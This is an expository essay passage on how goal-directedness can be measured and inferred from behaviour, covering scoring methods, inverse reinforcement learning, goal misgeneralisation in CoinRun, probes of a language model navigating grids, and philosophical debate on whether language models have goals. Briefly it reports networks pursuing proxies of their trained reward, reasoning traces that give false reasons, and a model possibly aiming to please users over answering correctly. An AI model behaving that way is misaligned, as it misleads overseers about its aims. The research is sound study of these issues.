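In principle, the same comparison could cover any device that a computer program can describe, with shorter descriptions counting as more probable. A stone's fall is easier to describe with Newton's laws than with a wish to reach the ground. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally short. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose a good move directly from the position. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while describing it as wanting to win at Go takes only a few words. By this reasoning, Block's machine would also be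 an agent, because its table is far longer than the instruction to reply sensibly.

However, a single program can work out the best action for any goal, and adding this program to a goal turns the description of an agent into the description of a device. If the program is k bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise much above 2ᵏ to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also including the time a description takes to compute, which penalises device descriptions that contain this program. But then almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose a compensating penalty on agent descriptions. We have to choose the size of that penalty, because it can't be determined from the behaviour.

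### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It begins with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to its worth. Its score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that the system pursues that utility function.

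In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A clumsy mouse may still be after the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) Here these policies are simply "go to the cheese with probability p", for every p from 0 to 1. The score uses whichever of them best predicts the mouse:

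MEG(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ ( ln π\*(action | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, π is the mouse's actual policy, π\* is one of the policies used to predict it, and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the mouse actually sees and does.

If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction has p = 0.8. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

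We can read these numbers as evidence that the mouse isn't choosing at random. Each run by the perfect mouse doubles the odds against chance, so ten runs multiply them by 1,024. Ten typical runs by the 0.8 mouse multiply them by only about 7.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it avoids cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

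### The mouse that always turns right

Suppose a mouse turns right out of habit, whatever it sees. If the cheese is always on the right, the policy "always go to the cheese" predicts every turn, so the mouse gets the full score of 0.69.

Now suppose the cheese is on the left and right equally often. The policy "go to the cheese with probability p" gives a right turn a probability of p on half the runs and 1 − p on the other half. The average logarithm of these probabilities is ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p), which is highest when p = 0.5. With that value, the policy does no better than chance, so the score is 0.

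| Runs with cheese on the right | Always goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 | Always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the top row, the mouse with the habit scores higher than a clumsy mouse that actually follows the cheese. In the middle row they score the same, because both get the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

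The always-right mouse has the same policy in every row, and only the position of the cheese changes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour under particular conditions, and that it can change when the conditions do. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating the score under interventions, like those in the causal definition of agents, might separate true goals from goals that only happen to fit the behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

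The score does use some counterfactuals. To calculate it, we need to know what would have happened if the mouse had gone the other way, so a record of what it did isn't enough. But these counterfactuals only cover the effects of the mouse's actions, and to detect the habit we need to know what the mouse would do if the cheese were somewhere else.

Even by moving the cheese, we can't fully explain the behaviour of the mouse that always turns right. If we score it on reaching the right-hand square rather than the cheese, it gets 0.69 in every row. It may turn right out of habit, or it may like that square. To find out which, we would have to change the floor so that turning right took it to the left.

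We could also score the mouse on the turns it makes, but anything that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for its own actions if the choice of utility function is flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, and recommend measuring it towards outcomes other than the system's own actions.

### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

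In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use the same example of a mouse.

If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for getting it, so wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score in such cases is 0, since all policies do equally well and knowing the goal doesn't help to predict behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. All behaviour does score equally, but this is because none of it is evidence of the goal, so the objection doesn't refute the measure. However, the measure also gives 0 to a mouse that is searching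 hard for cheese that isn't there. Like the explorer looking for a city of gold, this mouse has a goal that can't be identified from its results. To detect the goal, we would have to include runs in which there was cheese to find.

In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how we set up the model. If falling in is the only outcome we score, all policies again do equally well and the score is 0. The score could be higher only if we also counted how the mouse got there, but then we would be measuring a different goal. So this case isn't a counterexample to the measure either, provided that we read 0 as a lack of evidence. Filan's gardener, with her neighbour standing by, would also score 0 for keeping her plant alive, although that was her goal.

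The measure does less well when we can describe a goal at different levels of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now, keep it for later or just stop being hungry. We can test some of these alternatives, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but the score doesn't identify the right level of description. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through whether it eats, its score for eating is at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. A high score for eating therefore can't show that the mouse wants food for its own sake.

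They found a similar problem in a simulation where an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the agent's score for reaching it, added up over many moves, fell from 37.8 to 16.8. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence. But a search through other possible goals found a narrower one that scored about 34, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares. This narrower goal predicted the agent's behaviour better than the one the researchers had given it. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection defeats the claim that the score identifies the agent's goal, but we can still use the score to compare goals we have already described.

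Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other move. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the arrows in the model form a loop, which the formula doesn't allow. We could remove the loop by assuming that each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment earlier, and then score one mouse while treating the other as part of its surroundings. But that score would hold only as long as the second mouse kept the same policy. If the second mouse is bluffing, and would change its tactics whenever the first did, we have to work out how each would respond to the other. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Their objection limits where we can use the measure, but doesn't refute it.

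They conclude that a score shows only how well a model fits a system, and they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. The example of the always-right mouse partly supports their conclusion, because the mouse's score also depends on the outcome and conditions we choose. But once we have chosen them, how well the cheese predicts the mouse's turns doesn't depend on us.

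### Wanting cheese or failing to avoid it

A mouse that always runs to the cheese may want it and be good at getting it. Or it may want to avoid cheese and be so irrational that it always chooses the worst action for its purpose. These two mice would do the same thing in every maze, so we couldn't tell them apart by changing the maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns what it wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. This is true even if we know exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

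The irrational mouse is only slightly more complicated to describe than the normal mouse, because we just add two minus signs to the normal mouse's description, one to the reward and one to the planner. Other strange hypotheses are about as simple as any that fit the mouse's behaviour. The mouse might want nothing and follow its rule regardless, or it might want only to make exactly the moves it makes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases is more complex than these hypotheses, so a preference for simplicity would lead us away from it.

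To get further, we have to assume something about how rational the agent is or what it is likely to want. Dennett's procedure starts by assuming that a creature is rational and wants what is good for it. The fact that evolution favours useful behaviour isn't enough to justify these assumptions, because the irrational mouse would be as well fed as the normal one.

The result is less damaging to tests of goal-directedness than to theories of what agents want. Both mice go to the cheese wherever we put it, and we can discover that by moving it. But we can't discover from their behaviour whether a mouse wants the cheese or is trying to avoid it and always failing.

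### Choosing the mazes

We can learn much more if we assume that the agent always does what is best for it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption and asked what an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. If she can make any action lead anywhere, she can measure how much the agent values each place as precisely as she likes. But she can't discover the units or the zero point, since an agent with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 behaves like one with rewards of 10, 20 and 30. She also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and its choices just happened to fit.

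The experimenter finds the best and worst places by offering the agent choices between pairs, and then offers each remaining place against a gamble. Suppose cheese is the best thing, worth 1, and an empty corner is the worst, worth 0. If a mouse prefers a nut to a 50 per cent chance of cheese, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of cheese to the nut, then the nut is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Offering a 62.5 per cent chance would halve that range. Because one environment can include many choices, she would need only about 21 environments to measure the value of 100 places to within 0.01: seven to find the best place, seven to find the worst, and seven to test the gambles.

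Real experimenters have much less control, but they can often build walls. Suppose an agent walks through square B to reach square A. It may like both squares, or B may just be on the way. If walls then make A much further away and the agent stops at B instead, B must be attractive too.

Amin and Singh simulated this on a 10 × 10 grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With only one maze, the best method's largest error on any square averaged more than 5. After 25 mazes, this error fell to 0.27 if a program chose each maze to rule out as many remaining possibilities as it could. With mazes picked at random, it was still 0.97 at best, almost the full value of a smaller reward. An experimenter can therefore learn more by choosing interventions carefully than by picking them at random.

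### Predicting a choice nobody has seen

Sometimes we have to predict what an agent will do in new conditions before we can test it there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the extent to which we can do this from past behaviour. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in familiar conditions, and that the agent does whatever is best, according to this model, for a utility we can observe.

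In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Among the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, B cures everyone and A cures half. Suppose that everyone then starts taking another drug, which brings their blood pressure to that level. Among the original 40 per cent, B still cures more patients than A, by 20 per cent of all patients. But nobody has seen how the treatments affect the other 60 per cent at their new blood pressure. The AI system may believe that B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points (20 − 60 to 20 + 60). We can't rule out either choice, even though we know that the system is competent.

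If 80 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, B's advantage among them would have been 40 points. The other 20 per cent couldn't have reversed that advantage, so we could have predicted that the system would choose B.

Watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something relevant has changed, without learning how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. The range also widens if the agent may value something that is only correlated with the utility we can observe. An experimenter can avoid these problems by putting the agent in the new conditions, perhaps in a simulation, and seeing what it chooses.

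### What an adaptable agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked instead what we can infer about an agent that has already coped with many changes. They proved that in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an agent that makes the best choice under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its utility. An agent whose choices are only nearly the best must have learned an approximate model.

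The proof shows how to recover the model from the points where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a woman guesses each day whether it will rain, and an experimenter makes it rain on a known share of days, chosen at random. If she changes her guess from "dry" to "rain" once that share passes 37.5 per cent, she is acting as if the natural chance of rain were 20 per cent, because the total chance of rain is then 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Changes to other variables show what she takes to cause what. If she usually relies on a barometer but ignores it when she knows someone has set the needle by hand, she is treating the reading as a sign of rain, not a cause.

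The theorem covers only problems, such as guessing the weather, in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the things its utility depends on. It doesn't apply to a mouse in a maze, because the mouse's steps change where it is. The theorem also requires a far larger set of changes than psychologists have tried on any animal. Some competent agents need to know less. According to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), an optimal agent that considers only immediate results doesn't need to learn how likely its actions are to lead from one situation to another.

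Richens and Everitt show that the causal information is in the agent's choices, whatever produces them. Even a complete lookup table like Block's would contain it, so "learned a causal model" does not mean that the agent has a separate map of causes inside it.

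## Trained networks and language models when the task is changed

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising one series of moves, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

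In training, running to the right and going for the coin always earned the same reward, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other. Similarly, if the cheese in the T-shaped maze is always on the right, an onlooker cannot tell whether the goal is to reach the cheese or to turn right. Langosco and colleagues call the coin result goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but it seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

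### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

A network that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that its network got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a network that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their network missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some effect on the network's behaviour.

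The network might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable, and the network went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of this actor-critic network that predicts reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and making a coin visible had no clear effect on those estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, with the actor moving right and the critic predicting reward near the wall.

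The network could be running right out of habit, as an overtrained rat presses a lever, or because its goal is to get as far right as possible. It gets past obstacles in levels it has never seen, which a fixed series of movements could not do. To separate habit from goal, an experimenter could swap the controls so that the button for "right" moves the character left. But the network's weights no longer change after training, so it would probably fail to adapt, as most of Hershberger's chicks did. For the same reason, the network considered apart from its training generally wouldn't be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition.

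Langosco and colleagues found similar results in three other games.

| In training | In the test | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese was always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese was somewhere else | Went to the top right corner |
| The reward was for reaching a yellow diagonal line | The maze contained a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys opened chests, which earned the reward, and there were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

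Nothing in training had settled whether the colour or the shape mattered, so it would be unfair to call the choice of the gem a mistake. The key collector's behaviour is more clearly a mistake, since half the keys were useless to it. The game displayed the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the network occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach those instead of opening a chest.

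More varied training helps. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins wherever they were. In the maze, however, the network kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large area, so there is no obvious rule for how much variety is enough. The *CoinRun* paper also tried a training method that let the network keep learning in the new levels without reward information. This network went back for a coin where the standard one stayed stuck.

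### Directions across Manhattan

The coin network kept its skill but lost the intended goal, whereas in another experiment the skill itself was fragile. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on records of New York taxi rides. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. The networks never saw the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

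One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. When researchers gave it pairs of places it had not seen together, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. Another network learned from 91 million random walks through the streets, and almost all of its routes were valid too.

To test detours, the researchers left the streets open but, with a fixed probability at each step, replaced the network's turn with another legal one picked at random. The network had to continue from there, and they made sure it could still reach the destination.

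| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training set averaged nearly 40 steps. If the test routes were about as long, a 1 per cent chance of a forced turn at each step would give about a third of them at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single forced turn seems to have usually been enough to make a route invalid.

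The researchers had other evidence that this network lacked a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for recognising this, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the random-walk network's directions, it included streets that would have to pass over other streets. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because correct directions with the same rate of random errors produced a map much closer to the real one.

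Yet nearly every turn that the networks proposed was legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why that proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

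A detour can fail because of a bad map, as it did for the rats with damage to the hippocampus, and not only because a goal is missing. The training data for the shortest-route network also contained no journeys that went wrong and recovered. After a forced turn, the directions so far might no longer be the start of any shortest route, whereas random walks include wrong turns of every kind. Similarly, a network trained on artificially generated games of the board game Othello played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

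### Unable or not trying

When a system fails to reach a goal, we need to know whether it was able to. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure for language models that takes this into account. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says the measure assesses how goal-directed a model is, given the abilities that the task requires. Everitt and colleagues found that a model's goal-directedness differs from its performance and carries over from one task to another.

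To see why the two can differ, suppose a task has two steps, finding the tallest of several blocks and moving it to a shelf. We test two models on each step separately, and then on the whole task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the tallest block | 80% | 50% |
| Moves a block to the shelf | 90% | 60% |
| Expected success on the whole task | 72% | 30% |
| Actual success on the whole task | 36% | 30% |

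The expected figures are the product of the success rates for the two steps, assuming the steps are independent. Model A succeeds more often than B, but only half as often as its abilities would allow. It may have measured two blocks and guessed the rest. Model B is less able but does as well as it can. Judging by the last row alone, we would have called A more goal-directed.

This method assumes the models try their best when we test each step. If a model was careless in those tests too, the method would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. The whole task may also need an ability that neither test covers, such as remembering which block was tallest, and then a model could fall short even if it was trying its best.

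### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues separated ability from goal-directedness in another way, by changing a task without making it harder and then looking inside the network. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that anyone can download. They showed the model a whole square grid as text, with one symbol per square, and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from completely open to a maze with no loops. The model attempted ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ten times each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

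On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Every move was optimal on the open grids, but only 67 per cent of moves were optimal in the densest mazes. We would expect this pattern from something that is trying to reach the goal but has limited ability. It would also fit a crude rule such as "step towards the goal", which works until a wall is in the way.

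The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, transposed them, or swapped the start and goal. These changes don't make a grid harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. A network with a habit of going right, like the one that ran past the coin, would have done much worse on many of the altered grids. The comparison covered 300 pairs of grids, though a small effect could still have gone undetected.

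In another test, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time, and almost 99 per cent of its moves were optimal. This counts against the crude rule of only stepping towards the goal, which would not direct the model to fetch a key.

Next, the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were not optimal, but 75 per cent of those went towards the key, so the key seems to have caused most of them. When two routes were equally short and one passed over a useless key, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, although a model indifferent to keys should have shown no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it, but that difference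 could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions. The model resembles the network that collected keys instead of opening chests, although nobody had rewarded this model for finding keys in these grids. An experimenter could measure how strongly the key attracts the model by moving the key further from the shortest route and counting the extra steps the model takes to get it, much as Liu and colleagues used higher barriers to show how much a character valued its goals.

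### The map inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a wrong move comes from a weak goal or a mistaken view of the grid. Arghal and colleagues also used probes, partly because Rajcic and Søgaard had raised doubts about measuring goals from behaviour. A probe is a small separate network trained to identify some fact from another network's internal activity, in this case what was on each square.

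The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time overall. On average, they placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but they often missed walls. The model produces a chain of reasoning before each move, and the probes' accuracy fell from 75 per cent before that reasoning to 60 per cent after it. Other probes predicted the model's coming moves. Their accuracy on the next move rose from 42 per cent before the reasoning to 66 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Plans of five or more moves were easier to read before the reasoning than after it.

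Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map recovered by the probes. On average, 58 per cent of its mistaken moves would have been correct on that map. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but some of the matches must be luck, since a wrong move on one map is often right on a slightly different one. The recovered map was also a worse guide to the model's behaviour than the real grid. The model's moves were optimal 82.5 per cent of the time on the recovered map and 87 per cent on the real one, so the probes had missed some of what the model was using. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing several possible positions for the model and its goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

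A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers took internal activity from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else and copied it into the original run. This changed the model's choices only when they copied it into every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. There is better evidence that a network trained on Othello uses the information probes find in it. When researchers altered the activity that stood for a black piece so that it stood for a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

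Arghal and colleagues stopped using grids with hidden areas because the models did so badly on them. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The researchers suspect that these models had not been trained on similar problems. When a model does this badly, it is hard to tell whether it is unable to reach the goal or is not pursuing it. The result covers only the models they tested, and newer ones may do better.

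### A new agent for every conversation

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to having beliefs and goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, partly from probes like those used on the Othello network. They are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires.

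They worry mainly that a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. James's frog kept its goal and changed its route when its circumstances changed. If rewording a request in a way unrelated to the goal changes what the model seems to be pursuing, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing that goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. We could test this by changing the circumstances within a conversation, for instance by taking away a tool the model was using, and seeing whether it finds another way to pursue the same goal. On this view, ChatGPT is not a single agent with lasting goals, but agents can be short-lived.

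The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. This could explain almost any answer, just as almost any goal could explain why a cat crouches. To test it, we would have to find cases where pleasing the user and a rival goal, such as giving correct answers, lead to different behaviour, and predict what the model will do in each.

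Models that write and run software provide better evidence of stable dispositions, because they divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user sets the goal, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that training and instructions may leave a model with a patchwork of competing tendencies. The user's role in setting the goal is the least troubling of these. A torpedo's target also comes from someone else, and a courier who follows instructions still has the goal of delivering the parcel. A patchwork is a more serious problem, because we could not predict what the model would do when its tendencies conflict.

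### From an answer to a goal

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that philosophers have made the question harder than it is. They argue roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and so has beliefs.
3. Answering a question is an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
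4. So ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals.

They present these links as reasonable inferences that would take strong evidence to overturn, not as true by definition. They also warn against treating mistakes as evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

This warning applies to the taxi network, which may have learned many routes through Manhattan without learning how they fit together. Its failure after a wrong turn therefore doesn't show that it had learned nothing about the city. Tolman would have called its map narrow. But we could only find out whether it had learned how the routes fit together by forcing it off its route, and the reliable answers that Cappelen and Dever start from would have been the same either way.

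Their first step is also open to dispute. Block's machine gives sensible answers too, and if that counts as answering questions, the same argument implies that it has beliefs and goals. Cappelen and Dever can't easily reply that finding a giant table inside the machine is strong evidence that should overturn the inference, because they hold that the answers to their questions don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works inside.

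### Reading goals from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a system that would keep a running log of what an AI system believes and wants, based on its internal states and, where necessary, its environment. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. To avoid arguments about whether the program has a mind, Chalmers uses a broader notion of belief and desire that applies even to a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another.

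Nobody can yet produce such a log, and goals may be the hardest part. To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer. They can train one to find the pieces on an Othello board because they know where the pieces are, but they have no comparable list of a network's goals. Arghal and colleagues' probes could find the goal square, but the square's position is a fact about the grid. A model instructed to avoid the square would need to represent that position just as accurately.

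Many models also write out their reasoning, which often mentions goals, but this is an imperfect log. Chalmers cites evidence that such reasoning sometimes gives false reasons for what the model does, and it may leave out a good deal. One could check a stated goal with another behavioural experiment, changing the situation so that the goal calls for a different action.

Chalmers's later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is exactly what philosophers such as Dennett call a belief, except that Chalmers offers the definition only as a convenient label. We can therefore predict a model's behaviour from its quasi-desires without settling whether they are real desires. Chalmers also thinks each quasi-agent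 belongs to a particular conversation and its memory, which is close to Goldstein and Levinstein's idea that every conversation produces a new agent.

### An actor playing Romeo

Another view is that a language model plays characters, as an actor does. An actor playing Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. If the stagehands have put the wall in the wrong place, he will find another way to reach her, because the scene requires it. He passes James's test without being in love with her. A chatbot that pursues a user's goal around every obstacle might likewise be playing the part of a helpful assistant. This would also explain why its goals change so easily, since a few words can give it a different part.

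But the actor has his own goals, such as giving a good performance, and we could discover them by changing the play. If the director cut the balcony scene, the actor would stop going to the balcony, while a real Romeo would still try to see Juliet. It is less clear what would correspond to the actor in a language model. The underlying network learned to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rated highly, and we may have no better description of its goals than of the character's.

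Some philosophers reply that the character itself may have the beliefs and goals. It can keep the same dispositions through a long conversation, even if several copies of the network take turns producing its words. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's robot raises the same possibility, because Lin's beliefs are not those of Tex, who follows the instructions. If the character behaves consistently when its circumstances change, we can predict its behaviour from its goals whether or not it is only a role. Whether it is only a role matters when we want to know what would make the behaviour stop, since a new script would end a performance without necessarily changing anyone's goals.

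### Agency and moral standing

Goldstein and Levinstein say that one reason to ask whether a model has desires is to find out whether it can be harmed. According to one view of welfare, a being is worse off when its desires go unsatisfied, so evidence of desires would bear on whether a model has moral standing. But they add that moral standing may require more than desires, perhaps including consciousness, and they don't infer from a model's behaviour that it can be harmed. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book. They think their argument could be extended to show that things can go better or worse for ChatGPT, but leave the moral implications for later work. Chalmers's broader notion of a goal gives even less reason to infer moral standing, since it also covers thermostats, and hardly anyone thinks a thermostat can be wronged.
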